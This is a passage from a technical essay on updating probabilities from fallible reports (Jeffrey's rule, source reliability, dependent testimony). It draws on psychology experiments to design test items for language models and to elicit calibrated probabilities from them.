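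Munk and colleagues also warn that a new credence can conflict with the probabilities already in the model, while a likelihood ratio never does. Suppose a prompt states that a note reading "positive" should leave the doctor 70% sure of a positive result, and a note reading "negative" should leave the doctor 40% sure. Both figures are above the doctor's initial 34%, so either note would make the doctor more confident of a positive result. No source could produce such notes, because the doctor should then have been more confident before reading either one.

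### Why a fallible report takes two steps

The answer for the witness came from applying Bayes' rule to E and then Jeffrey's rule to H. As with the doctor's note, this agrees with conditioning on the report itself if the report depends on the test result and on nothing else about the patient, because rigidity then follows from the source model. Let R be the fact that the witness says "positive". The assumption means that P(R|E and H) = P(R|E), so Bayes' rule among patients with positive results gives

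P(H|E and R) = P(R|E and H) × P(H|E) / P(R|E) = P(H|E)

The same argument works for negative results, so Jeffrey's rule applies with P(E|R) as the new credence in E. Bayes' rule gives P(E|R) from the witness's error rates.

Counting patients confirms this. Of 1,000 patients, 340 test positive and 660 test negative. The witness says "positive" for 238 of the 340 and 198 of the 660, so 238 of the 436 "positive" reports are correct, or 54.6%. The 238 include 126 ill patients and the 198 include 6, so 132 of the 436 patients are ill, or 30.3%.

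The correct answer depends on what we assume about the witness. Suppose the witness has also seen the patients, and correctly reports 90% of positive results from ill patients but only 47.5% of positive results from well patients. The witness still reports 238 of the 340 positive results, and the credence in E is still 0.546. But now 162 of those 238 patients are ill, and the credence in the disease should be 0.385.

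A report about E is always weaker evidence about H than E itself would be. The original witness's statement raises the log-odds of a positive result by 0.85, and a positive result would raise the log-odds of the disease by 1.50, but the statement raises the log-odds of the disease by only 0.55. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) applies the same limit to a game in which a reporter draws a chip from one of two urns and announces its colour. Even if each urn held chips of a single colour, a report with reliability q could add at most log(q/(1−q)) to the log-odds that the chip came from a given urn. The paper's reporter is truthful 80% of the time, so the maximum is 1.39.

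The correct answer also depends on which claim the witness is reporting on. In *Probabilistic reasoning with uncertain evidence*, Vomlel works through an example in which 20% of patients are ill and a source is right 70% of the time about whether a patient is ill. After a positive report, the probability of illness is 7/19, or about 0.37. The clinic has the same proportion of ill patients and a witness with the same error rate, but this witness reports on the test rather than the illness, so the probability is 0.303.

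### What an accuracy figure leaves out

So far, "right 70% of the time" has meant that reports are correct for 70% of results that are actually positive and 70% of results that are actually negative. Doctors call these two rates sensitivity and specificity. Vomlel distinguishes them from accuracy, the share of all reports that are correct, and from positive predictive value, the share of positive reports that are correct.

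If we know only the witness's accuracy, a wide range of answers is possible. Suppose the witness reports the result correctly for 70% of all patients in the clinic. One such witness never misses a positive result but reports 45% of negative results as positive. Another reports only 12% of positive results as positive but never gives a false alarm. After a report of "positive", the credence in the disease should be 0.295 with the first witness and 0.529 with the second.

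Jeffrey's rule applies again when the witness has a positive predictive value of 70%. That figure is already the probability of E given the report, so the answer is 0.380. This is correct only if the figure comes from patients like these, because the same witness would have a higher predictive value on a ward where most tests are positive.

### A source that picks one of several options

Many questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose that a source names one of K options, is right with probability r whichever option is correct, and otherwise picks evenly among the K−1 wrong ones. If option A is correct, the source names A with probability r. If some other option is correct, it names A with probability (1−r)/(K−1). The likelihood ratio for A is the same against every rival, so it doesn't matter how the remaining probability is divided among them:

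new odds on A = old odds on A × (K−1)r/(1−r)

The report therefore adds log((K−1)r/(1−r)) to the log-odds on A, whatever the starting credence. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses the four-option version (K = 4) as the standard for how far a hint with a stated accuracy should shift a language model's credence.

| Stated accuracy | Shift with 2 options | Shift with 4 options |
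|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | −1.85 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.95 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.04 |

A report from a source at chance accuracy (one in K) has no effect. If the source's accuracy is below chance, its report should count against the option it names. With four options, an answer that starts at 25% rises to 95% if a 95% accurate source names it, and falls to 5% if a 5% accurate source does. At 0% accuracy the formula gives minus infinity, because a source that is never right rules out whatever it names. The shifts at 5% and 95% accuracy are equal and opposite for two options but not for four, because ruling out one of four answers is less informative than finding the correct one.

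The formula holds only if wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options. Suppose that each of four options is equally likely to be correct, and that a student is right 70% of the time but always picks B when wrong. This student always says B when B is correct, and an overall accuracy of 70% means the student also says B 40% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio for an answer of B is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 instead of 7, and the shift is 0.92 instead of 1.95. If the student says C, C must be right. A prompt that only states that the student "gets 70% of these questions right" doesn't include how the errors are distributed, so the designer needs to add that.

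### When the source's reliability is unknown

Often the source's error rate is unknown. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random, so a report is also evidence about its source. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) describes how Bayes' rule then revises both the credence in the claim and the credence that the source is reliable.

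Let t be the credence that the source is reliable. A report of "positive" has probability t + (1−t)/2 if E is true and (1−t)/2 if E is false, so its overall probability is P(E) × t + (1−t)/2. Bayes' rule gives

new P(E) = P(E) × (t + (1−t)/2) / (P(E) × t + (1−t)/2)

new t = P(E) × t / (P(E) × t + (1−t)/2)

In the clinic, with t = 0.5, credence in a positive result rises from 0.34 to 0.607 and credence in the disease rises from 0.20 to 0.333. Trust in the source falls from 0.50 to 0.405. It falls whenever P(E) is below one half, because a coin-flipper is then more likely than a truthful source to say "positive".

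The second credence makes no difference for this patient. The source is right with probability 0.75 on average, and a witness known to be right 75% of the time would lead to the same 0.607. But the doctor should now expect the source to be right about 70% of the time, so its note on the next patient should count for less.

But whether a surprising report lowers trust depends on how unreliable sources behave. Suppose careless staff tick a box without looking, choosing "negative" 90% of the time and "positive" 10%. A "positive" report is then good evidence that someone looked, so trust rises from 0.50 to 0.77 and the credence in a positive result rises to 0.85. An item that describes a source as "possibly unreliable" therefore needs to state how probable unreliability is and how an unreliable source would behave.

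The phrase "70% reliable" is especially easy to misread. Madsen and colleagues use a reliability of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the source is the truthful kind. Such a source is right 85% of the time, because the other kind flips a coin and is right half the time. The credence in the disease would be 0.402, compared with 0.303 for a source that is right 70% of the time.

### How the report came to be made

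A report can be true and still mislead someone who ignores why they received it. *Updating Probabilities* illustrates this with a puzzle. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. If prisoner a conditions only on "b will be executed", their probability of surviving rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But naming c would have had the same effect, so prisoner a would become more hopeful whichever name the jailer gave.

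The right answer depends on whom the jailer would name if a is spared and both b and c are to die. If he would choose at random, a's chance of being spared is still 1/3 after he names b. If he would always name b, it is 1/2. If he would always name c, then hearing "b" means that a will die.

*Updating Probabilities* gives the general condition that conditioning on the content of a report is correct only if the report was equally probable in every possible situation that fits its content. Jeffrey's rule has a parallel condition. The report must be equally probable in every situation where E is true, and equally probable in every situation where E is false. In the clinic, this means assuming that the witness's words depend only on the test result.

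Selective reporting is an easy way to break these conditions by accident. Suppose a colleague writes "a test came back positive". If the patient had only one test, the credence in the disease should be 0.529. Now suppose the patient had three tests with unrelated errors, and the colleague would report any positive result but no negative ones. At least one test comes back positive for 99.9% of ill patients, but also for 48.8% of well ones, so the credence should be only 0.339.

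Some reports don't fit either rule. In a puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a lost soldier named Judy Benjamin thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Blue territory and two in Red. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in Red's headquarters area. The message changes a conditional probability, but Jeffrey's rule needs new credences in a set of exclusive possibilities. The usual generalization of the rule picks the distribution that satisfies the message and is closest to her original one, as measured by relative entropy. This raises her credence in Blue from 0.50 to about 0.53. Any odds other than even would also raise it, although the message seems to contain no information about which territory she is in. A fuller model of what headquarters might have said can leave Blue at 0.50, which is arguably more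 sensible, but few prompts would include such a model.

### Which wordings can be scored

Even specialists fill gaps in a question differently. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (Jacobs, 2024) describes a small, informal survey of colleagues in AI and medical statistics. Jacobs sent about a hundred of them a problem in which two of three tests for a disease were positive, without stating whether all three were on the same person, and seventeen replied. When asked how likely this set of results was, 31% treated each test as if it were on a new person and 29% treated all three as if they were on one person. Some then switched to the one-person reading to update the probability of disease. A language model that chose either reading would be interpreting the problem as some specialists did.

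A few words in a prompt can change which answer is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) sometimes told models that a source had reported a probability for a coin landing heads, and that checks had found the source's past reports accurate 95% or 55% of the time. In other prompts, they told the model to assume the probability, or even to treat it as exact "regardless of any observations". A reader should discount the source's figure according to its record and drop it if the coin behaves differently, but should do neither when told to treat the figure as exact.

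The correct answer also depends on who states the source's reliability. In the witness items of *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), the reliability figure is part of the witness's own testimony, and the paper treats a separate audit that contradicts it as a different problem. A witness who claims to be right 70% of the time may be wrong about that figure, so it is safer to have the narrator state it.

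In the table below, the credence in the disease starts at 0.20. For the wordings that mention a witness or a note, we assume that the report depends only on the test result, and the full item should state this assumption.

| Wording in the prompt | Rule | Correct credence in the disease |
|---|---|---|
| "The test was positive. This is certain, and it was the only test." | Conditionalization on E | 0.529 |
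| "Taking everything into account, you are now 70% sure that the test was positive." | Jeffrey's rule | 0.380 |
| "Among patients like this one, 70% of notes reading 'positive' are correct. This note reads 'positive'." | Jeffrey's rule, with 0.70 as the new P(E) | 0.380 |
| "The witness says 'positive' after 70% of positive results and 30% of negative ones. The witness says 'positive'." | Bayes' rule on E, then Jeffrey's rule on H | 0.303 |
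| "This evidence is twice as likely to appear after a positive result as after a negative one." | Virtual evidence for E, then Jeffrey's rule on H | 0.284 |
| "The note reads 'positive'. Its author is equally likely to be someone who is always right or someone who flips a coin." | Bovens and Hartmann's model, then Jeffrey's rule on H | 0.333 |
| "A colleague says, 'I'm 70% sure it was positive.'" | Too ambiguous: the colleague's starting credence is missing | 0.380 if the colleague started at 34%, 0.303 if at 50% |
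| "A witness with 70% accuracy says it was positive." | Too ambiguous: the two error rates are missing | Anywhere from 0.295 to 0.529 |
| "A 70% reliable source says it was positive." | Too ambiguous: "reliable" has two meanings | 0.303 or 0.402, among others |
| "The witness says it was positive and claims to be right 70% of the time." | Too ambiguous: nobody else vouches for the figure | None |
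| "A test came back positive." | Too ambiguous: the number of tests and the reason for mentioning this one are missing | 0.529 for a single test, 0.339 for the best of three |
| "The test was probably positive." | Too ambiguous: there is no number and no source model | None, beyond a range of 0.030 to 0.529 |

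## Test designs from experiments on people

Since the 1960s, psychologists have given people problems much like the doctor's note and compared their answers with the rules of probability. The same designs can be used to test a language model, and the experiments also show which mistakes people tend to make. In a good test item, each of these mistakes leads to a different number.

### Direct tests of Jeffrey's rule

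Zhao and Osherson (2010), in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, tested whether people's conditional probabilities stay fixed, as rigidity (which they call "invariance") requires. In their first experiment, participants estimated probabilities for the events in Jeffrey's candlelight example. The second used two new scenarios, one in which invariance seems justified and one in which it doesn't. The estimates roughly conformed to Jeffrey's rule, and an online repeat of the second experiment with 330 people gave very similar results.

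The pairing of scenarios is worth copying. A model that has only memorized Jeffrey's formula will do well whenever rigidity holds, so the test also needs items where rigidity fails, such as the one about the witness who has also seen the patient.

Testing invariance itself requires asking for P(H|E) and P(H|not E) both before and after the note. People remember their first answers and may repeat them to be consistent. A model can avoid this by answering each question in a fresh conversation, but separating the questions also makes the task harder. Evans, Thompson and Over asked people for the probabilities of premises and conclusions and checked whether the answers were coherent. People did better than chance, and much better when the statements appeared together as an inference than when they judged them in separate tasks. It therefore makes sense to test a model both ways, to see whether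 it can give coherent answers when the questions appear together and whether its answers are still coherent when they don't.

*Categorical induction from uncertain premises* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Over, 2014) studied how people extend an uncertain fact about one animal to another. For example, if there is an 80% chance that falcons have an ulnar artery, how likely is it that robins have one? Jeffrey's rule came close to the average judgment in some cases, but regression and correlation analyses of three studies suggested that participants concentrated on whichever part of the formula had the highest overall probability.

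Over and Hadjichristidis, in *Uncertain premises and Jeffrey's rule*, had earlier described a similar result. Their participants read that scientists were "80% certain" that robins had a particular neurotransmitter, and judged whether falcons had it too. The researchers tried to predict these judgments from the two terms of Jeffrey's rule, P(H|E) × new P(E) and P(H|not E) × new P(not E), but only the first term consistently influenced them.

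This is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. When new P(E) is 0.8, the second term can't be larger than 0.2, so it can have little effect on anyone's answer. The wording also leaves participants to decide whether to adopt the scientists' 80% as their own credence. Someone who settled on 60% would miss the predicted answer because of how they read the question, even if they then applied the rule correctly. "There is an 80% chance" is a better wording for a test of propagation.

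The clinic example would barely detect a model that ignores the second term, because only 3% of patients with a negative result have the disease. If the credence in a positive result is 0.7, the full rule gives 0.380 and the first term alone gives 0.371. An item detects this error better if H is still fairly likely when E is false. Suppose P(H|E) is 0.8, P(H|not E) is 0.4, and E starts at 0.5, so H starts at 0.60. The item then gives a new credence in E of either 0.7 or 0.3.

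| Strategy | Answer if new P(E) = 0.7 | Answer if new P(E) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Use only the term for E | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Use only the larger term | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Treat the likelier of E and not E as certain | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Treat E as certain | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the right-hand column separates all five strategies, which is a reason to include items where E is probably false. Averages can also mislead. If half of a model's answers in the middle column were 0.80 and the other half were 0.56, their mean would be 0.68, the right answer, even though every answer was wrong.

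### Chains of uncertain evidence

The strategy of treating the likelier state as certain comes from research on cascaded inference, where people reason from evidence to a hypothesis through one or more uncertain steps. Schum (1973), introducing a journal issue on the subject, described each event as a link in a chain from what people observe to the hypothesis that interests them. In the same issue, Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, discussed the idea that people handle such chains with this "best guess" strategy. A doctor using it who thinks a test was probably positive reasons about the disease as though the test was definitely positive, perhaps lowering the final probability a little to allow for doubt.

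Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, tested how 22 soldiers who had recently trained to interpret images used information about a source's reliability. Each problem showed two urns with opposite contents, such as 90 red and 10 blue balls in one and 10 red and 90 blue in the other. A coin toss decided which urn to draw from, and an agent then reported the colours of one or five balls. The soldiers knew how often the agent told the truth, which was 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100% of the time. They named the more likely urn and gave odds in its favour.

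In 1,320 five-ball problems, the soldiers picked the less likely urn only once, so their choice of urn revealed almost nothing. A test that checks only whether a model's probabilities move in the right direction would be just as uninformative.

The odds were much more revealing. At the end of the session, Johnson asked the soldiers how they had worked them out. The analysis left out one soldier, who had given odds below 1. Of the other 21, 20 said that they multiplied by the agent's reliability. The correct calculation has to include the possibility that the ball was the other colour and the agent lied. If a share p of the balls in the favoured urn are the reported colour, and the agent's reliability is r, then the odds for a single ball are

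(p × r + (1−p) × (1−r)) / ((1−p) × r + p × (1−r))

The table compares these odds with the result of multiplying by reliability, for the most and least lopsided urns in the experiment.

| Agent's reliability | 95 to 5 urns: correct odds | 95 to 5 urns: multiplying | 75 to 25 urns: correct odds | 75 to 25 urns: multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 17.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
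| 80% | 3.3 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Unreliability should weaken strong evidence far more than weak evidence. In the 95 to 5 urns, a ball of the rarer colour turns up only 5% of the time, but a 90% reliable agent reports the wrong colour 10% of the time. Most of the doubt comes from the agent, so the urn's lopsided contents no longer help much. Johnson reports that Schum, DuCharme and DePitts had found the same weakness in people when they made the evidence uncertain by flashing it briefly on a screen.

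With five balls, the soldiers said they multiplied the odds for one ball by the difference between the numbers of red and blue balls, and then by the reliability. This method can give odds that are too low or too high. For five red balls from the 95 to 5 urns, it gives 95 to 1 with a perfectly reliable agent, when the correct odds are about 2.5 million to 1. With a 60% reliable agent who lies independently about each ball, it gives 57 to 1, when the correct odds are only 6.2 to 1. The soldiers' actual answers followed a similar pattern, mostly too cautious, but less so as reliability fell, and generally too confident at 60%.

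The perfectly reliable agent provides a baseline for each person. Johnson multiplied each soldier's odds for that agent by the reliability of the other agents. The result correlated with the soldier's answers at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.31 for the correct odds. For a model, the same baseline distinguishes errors in reasoning about the urns from errors in accounting for the agent's reliability.

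Often more than one source reports on the same event. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, derived "adjusted likelihood ratios" for this case, covering both reports that agree and reports that conflict. If the sources' errors are independent of one another and of H, the ratio in favour of H is

(P(E|H) × a + P(not E|H) × b) / (P(E|not H) × a + P(not E|not H) × b)

where a is the probability of getting this set of reports if E is true, and b is the probability of getting it if E is false.

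Suppose three witnesses in the clinic, each right 70% of the time, all say that the test was positive. Then a is 0.343 and b is 0.027, so the ratio is 3.45, and the credence in the disease rises from 0.20 to 0.463. Their reports can't justify a credence above 0.529, which is what a certain positive result would justify. Applying the ratio for a single witness, 1.74, three times is therefore a mistake, because it gives 0.567.

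### Sources with a stated reliability

The soldiers' method would give considerable weight to an agent who lied half the time. Johnson's agents were never that unreliable, but *How does explicit reliability guide choices* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026) included sources that were right only 50% of the time and others that were usually wrong.

Across five online experiments, 140 participants had to decide whether the correct colour was red or blue. Six sources each predicted a colour, shown as a coloured square under the probability that the source was right. After seeing all six predictions, participants chose a colour and found out whether they were correct.

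A source that is right 35% of the time and predicts blue gives the same evidence as one that is right 65% of the time and predicts red. The experimenters could therefore replace one with the other without making the problem harder in principle. Participants made the best available choice in 84.4% of trials when the sources were right 50, 55 or 65% of the time, but in only 69.4% in another experiment, where the sources were right 50, 45 or 35% of the time. They gave too little weight to sources that were wrong more often than right, and 50% sources influenced them as though those sources were moderately reliable.

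Suppose two sources that are right 55% of the time predict red, two that are right 35% of the time predict blue, and two that are right 50% of the time predict one of each. Each colour has three predictions, but the correct probability of red is 0.84. Someone who ignores the 35% sources will answer 0.60, and someone who just counts predictions will answer 0.50.

Because participants only chose a colour, Ota and colleagues had to estimate the weight of each kind of source from many trials. But a model can give a probability after every prediction. The change in its log-odds is the weight it gave that source, which should be 0.62 for a 65% source, 0.20 for a 55% source and zero for a 50% source. The swap between 65% and 35% can reveal errors even without an answer key, because a model that gives different probabilities for two equivalent sets of predictions must be wrong about at least one.

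In the last two experiments, participants also rated how much a given kind of source had influenced their choice. Their ratings tracked that source's estimated influence, and they were aware that the 50% sources had affected them. A tester can easily adapt this part of the design to a language model by asking it which prediction mattered most, then deleting each prediction in turn and rerunning the prompt.

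### Sources of unknown reliability

Outside the laboratory, people are rarely told a source's reliability as a percentage. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which participants judged reliability from a short description of the source and from what the source said. In one, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, learned who had made it, and rated it again. The claim might be that plenty to drink is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, or that Valium is. The source was "Michael", described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. In a companion experiment, 131 people judged how reliable the source was instead of how convincing the claim was.

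People gave more weight to claims from sources they considered reliable, and they adjusted their opinion of the source according to how expected the claim was. A further experiment tested for this without mentioning reliability, by having the same source make two claims and checking whether the first changed the effect of the second.

The design can also help show how people think unreliable sources behave. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers at random, so its claims should not change belief. Olsson and Angere's model also allows for sources that tend to say the opposite of the truth, and a claim from such a source should make people believe the claim less. A test of language models can include both kinds of source if the prompt states which kind is possible.

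This design needs two changes to test how much a model updates. First, it should ask for probabilities, since no rule prescribes what a rating of 7 out of 10 for "convincing" should become. Second, it should state the source's error rate, because a description like "drug addict" brings in whatever the reader associates with drug addicts. A few items with descriptions are still worth keeping, since users normally present their sources that way.

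*Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) distinguishes two ways of including a source in a Bayesian analysis. Some researchers, among them Birnbaum and Mellers in 1983, combine the quality of the source and the strength of its evidence in one likelihood ratio. Others represent the source separately, as in the clinic example. A single ratio may describe someone's final answers well, but it can't show whether they misjudged the witness or misunderstood the blood test. A test meant to separate reading errors from propagation errors therefore needs to represent the source as a separate step.

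### Testimony that depends on other testimony

Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, tested whether people notice when sources have heard each other. Participants had to judge which of two urns was in use, one with 100 red and 20 blue balls and the other with the colours reversed. Some "friends" each looked at a ball from the chosen urn, which the participant couldn't see, and said which urn they thought it was. In one condition, the friends sat behind separate doors. In the other, they spoke in turn and heard the earlier guesses. The friends always agreed, and the participant then drew a ball of the opposite colour to their guess.

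Suppose each friend names the likelier urn and follows their own ball when the evidence is tied. If they guess in sequence, the first two friends who say "red" must both have seen a red ball. The third would then say "red" whatever colour they saw, so the third guess adds no evidence. Three independent guesses of "red" justify odds of 125 to 1 on the red urn, but three in sequence justify only 25 to 1. With seven friends, the odds rise to 78,125 to 1 for independent guesses but stay at 25 to 1 for guesses in sequence. In the Bayesian model that Xie and Hayes used, later guesses in a sequence add some evidence, but independent guesses still count for more.

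In the first experiment, 336 participants received guesses from three, five or seven friends. People changed their minds as the guesses came in, but it generally made little difference whether the friends had heard one another's guesses. This was also true in a second experiment, which paid people for accuracy. In a third, people who considered independent evidence more valuable gave it more weight, but they were a minority.

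Equal answers in the two conditions could mean that people gave too much weight to guesses made in sequence or too little to independent ones. Xie and Hayes therefore asked for a judgment after every guess, and researchers testing a model should do the same. The third experiment suggests also checking whether the model can explain why independent evidence is better, because a model that can explain this but doesn't use it in its answers has a different problem from one that can't.

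An easier version of the test makes a good control. In experiments by Whalen and colleagues that Xie and Hayes describe, all the informants sometimes looked at the same ball, and people did give their guesses less weight when this happened. If a model doesn't do the same, there is little point in testing it on subtler kinds of dependence.

In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) studied people playing a game in groups of three. In the game, the players had crash-landed on a planet where either two-thirds of the fish were red or two-thirds were blue. Over ten rounds, each player occasionally caught a fish. Depending on their place in the network, players could also see others' judgments, but not the catches those judgments were based on. The experimenters sometimes told the main player whether one of the others could see the third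 player's judgments, and sometimes didn't. The other two players were computer programs in the first experiment and people in the next two.

Fränken and colleagues compared people's answers with the predictions of three models. One left out the other players' judgments, one used them at face value, and one corrected for who could see whom. Most people's answers fitted the face-value model best. Taking judgments at face value is in principle a mistake, because it can count the same evidence twice. If player B catches a red fish and player C only repeats B's opinion, the odds on the red planet should be 2 to 1, but counting both opinions as independent evidence makes them 4 to 1.

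But the corrected model assumed that the other players also reasoned correctly, and it made systematic errors when Fränken and colleagues applied it to people's actual judgments. The right way to discount testimony therefore depends on how the sources behave. A prompt needs to state what each source saw, whom they heard, and how they turned this into a report. For a basic item, "C simply repeats what B says" is enough.

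### When caution is reasonable

The best-known finding from urn experiments is conservatism, the tendency to change beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. In a typical experiment, one bag holds 60% red and 40% blue chips, and another holds the reverse. As the experimenter draws chips from one of the bags, people become more confident about which bag it is, but too slowly. Psychologists have suggested that people misjudge how much evidence each chip provides, combine the evidence from several chips incorrectly, or stay too close to their initial beliefs.

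Corner and colleagues suggest that people don't fully trust the experimenter. Participants in the classic experiments had good reason not to, because the draws were often not random. The experimenter could identify the chips by touch and pick the colour the experiment called for. A participant who suspects something like this should treat each chip as a report from a fallible source. After five red chips in a row, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.88 for the mostly red bag, but 0.77 if the participant thinks each chip shows the true result of a random draw only 80% of the time. An observer who ignored this suspicion would call a participant who answered 0.77 conservative.

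If this explanation is right, conservatism should also be worse when the evidence is stronger, which is what experimenters typically find. The arithmetic is the same as in Johnson's urns, where a 10% chance of a false report reduces odds of 19 to 6.1, but odds of 3 only to 2.3.

Distrust isn't a complete explanation, though, because it can't account for overconfidence, and Johnson's soldiers were generally overconfident about the 60% reliable agent. If they had also doubted the experimenter, their odds should have been even lower. Corner and colleagues also treat suspicion about each chip as independent, though they acknowledge that this is arguably the wrong model, because all the chips come from the same experimenter. Someone who suspects that the whole sequence is rigged might reasonably learn very little from any number of chips. A more basic worry is that almost any shortfall will fit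 some level of distrust unless distrust can be measured separately.

The same question arises with a language model. A model that moves from 0.20 to 0.27 when the answer key says 0.303 may have made a mistake, or it may have allowed for the possibility that the prompt is wrong about the witness. Since users do sometimes give models false or careless information, a little doubt could be sensible. The tester can do several things to find out:

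- State in the narrator's voice how the draw took place and where the source's error rates came from, such as an audit of its past reports.
- Include items in which the result is certain. Doubts about the witness can't explain a shortfall there, although doubts about the prompt still could.
- Ask for the credence in E as well as H. If the model gives E too little credence but carries that figure through correctly, it has made a reading error or doesn't believe the stated reliability.
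- Add a sentence confirming that the information is accurate to half the items. If the shortfall shrinks, distrust was probably part of the cause.
- Estimate the level of distrust from some items and use it to predict the answers to others. This turns distrust from an excuse into a hypothesis that can fail.

### Designs worth copying

The problems about candlelit cloth and coloured balls appear in many textbooks, so a model may have seen them along with their answers. New stories and numbers reduce that risk in all these experiments. Running one model a hundred times is closer to asking one person the same question a hundred times than to testing a hundred people, so the tester needs many different items and several models to find out whether a result is general.

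The table adapts five designs to the clinic where the probability of disease starts at 0.20. Each design compares two prompts. Unless otherwise noted, a witness's report depends only on the test result.

| Design | First prompt | Second prompt | Correct credences in the disease | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance holds or fails (Zhao and Osherson) | A witness who knows only the test result says "positive" | A witness who has also seen the patient, and more often recognizes positive results in ill patients, says "positive" | 0.303 and 0.385 | Applying Jeffrey's rule when rigidity fails |
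| Perfect and imperfect sources (Johnson) | A witness who is always right says "positive" | A witness who is right 90% of the time says "positive" | 0.529 and 0.441 | Discounting by the wrong amount |
| Reversed sources (Ota and colleagues) | A witness who is right 65% of the time says "positive" | A witness who is right 35% of the time says "negative" | 0.274 in both | Ignoring a reliably wrong source or taking it at face value |
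| Learning about the source (*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*) | The author of a "positive" note has just made an unrelated claim with a prior probability of 2% | The same, but the claim had a prior probability of 98% | 0.209 and 0.388 | Failing to judge a source by what it says |
| Copied reports (Xie and Hayes) | Three witnesses, each right 70% of the time, separately see the result and say "positive" | One such witness says "positive" and two people repeat it | 0.463 and 0.303 | Counting copies as new evidence |

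In the fourth row, the author is equally likely to always tell the truth or to flip a coin, and follows the same rule for both statements. The note is identical in the two prompts, so any difference in the model's answers must come from its estimate of the author's reliability. A useful third version would leave out the earlier claim, which makes the right answer 0.333.

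## Getting probabilities from a model and checking their calibration

Each design in the last table compares a model's credences under two prompts, so the tester needs a method precise enough to tell 0.303 from 0.380. The three methods introduced earlier (stated numbers, next-word probabilities and counts of repeated answers) differ in the resources they require and the errors they introduce.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared versions of all three on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The costs below come from that paper and are multiples of the cost of asking for an answer alone.

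| Method | Procedure | Cost | Typical distortion | With models that reason before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Ask for a probability from 0 to 100% | 1.7 | Round numbers, and crowding at high values | Works |
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, and rescale them to add up to 1 | 1.0 | Often too extreme, and very sensitive to the preceding text | Misleading, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer |
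| Answer frequency | Ask the same question many times and count the answers | 4.0 for four runs | Measures consistency, and often gives 0 or 100% | Works, but gets expensive |

### Asking for a number

A typical prompt asks for the model's best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. This works for trivia but is confusing in a test of updating, because a model with a credence of 0.30 that a patient has a disease should guess that the patient is well and report 70% confidence in that guess. A safer prompt names the claim, as in "What is the probability that this patient has the disease?"

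Models' stated probabilities cluster on a few values. When Qwen3-32B labelled film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight different confidence levels, and more than half of its answers were given exactly 95%. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their confidence reports. The share for reasoning models was 61.1%, but individual models varied a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a multiple of 5% in 98.8% of its reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 18%, about what we would expect from whole percentages that weren't rounded to multiples of 5%.

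Rounding to the nearest 5% erases some differences between wordings in the clinic example. The correct answers of 0.284 and 0.303 both become 30%, while 0.380 becomes 40%. Rounding matters more near the ends of the scale, because going from 95% to 99% takes about as much evidence as going from 50% to 84%. If a model already gives the disease a probability of 100% before the note, no supporting evidence can raise it.

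Merdjanovska and colleagues reduce the clustering by averaging over the digits the model could print, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model is about to print "95". It gives the first digit a probability of 0.6 of being "9" and 0.4 of being "8", and the second a probability of 0.7 of being "5" and 0.3 of being "0". The first digit contributes 86 and the second 3.5, so the expected value is 89.5. On their four datasets, this method produced at least 630 distinct values without extra computation, compared with at most 12 for the printed numbers.

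The calculation treats the two digits as independent, which can cause errors where the first digit changes. If a model gives 89 and 90 equal probability and prints "90", the method gives 85, which is lower than either. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider this acceptable because the first digit matters most, and it probably is acceptable for ranking answers. But an error of 5 points is large compared with many of the updates in the clinic.

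A model's stated confidence may also reflect more than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then had to commit to its answer or withdraw it and reply "I don't know". Kumaran used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings predicted correctness and the decision to commit. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On average, AUROC was 0.16 higher for the decision to commit than for correctness. In non-reasoning models, token probabilities predicted the two about equally well.

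This suggests that a confidence rating partly measures how likely a model is to stick to its answer. The same may not be true for a question about a patient, where the model hasn't already given an answer. Still, this is another reason to ask how probable the claim is instead of how confident the model is.

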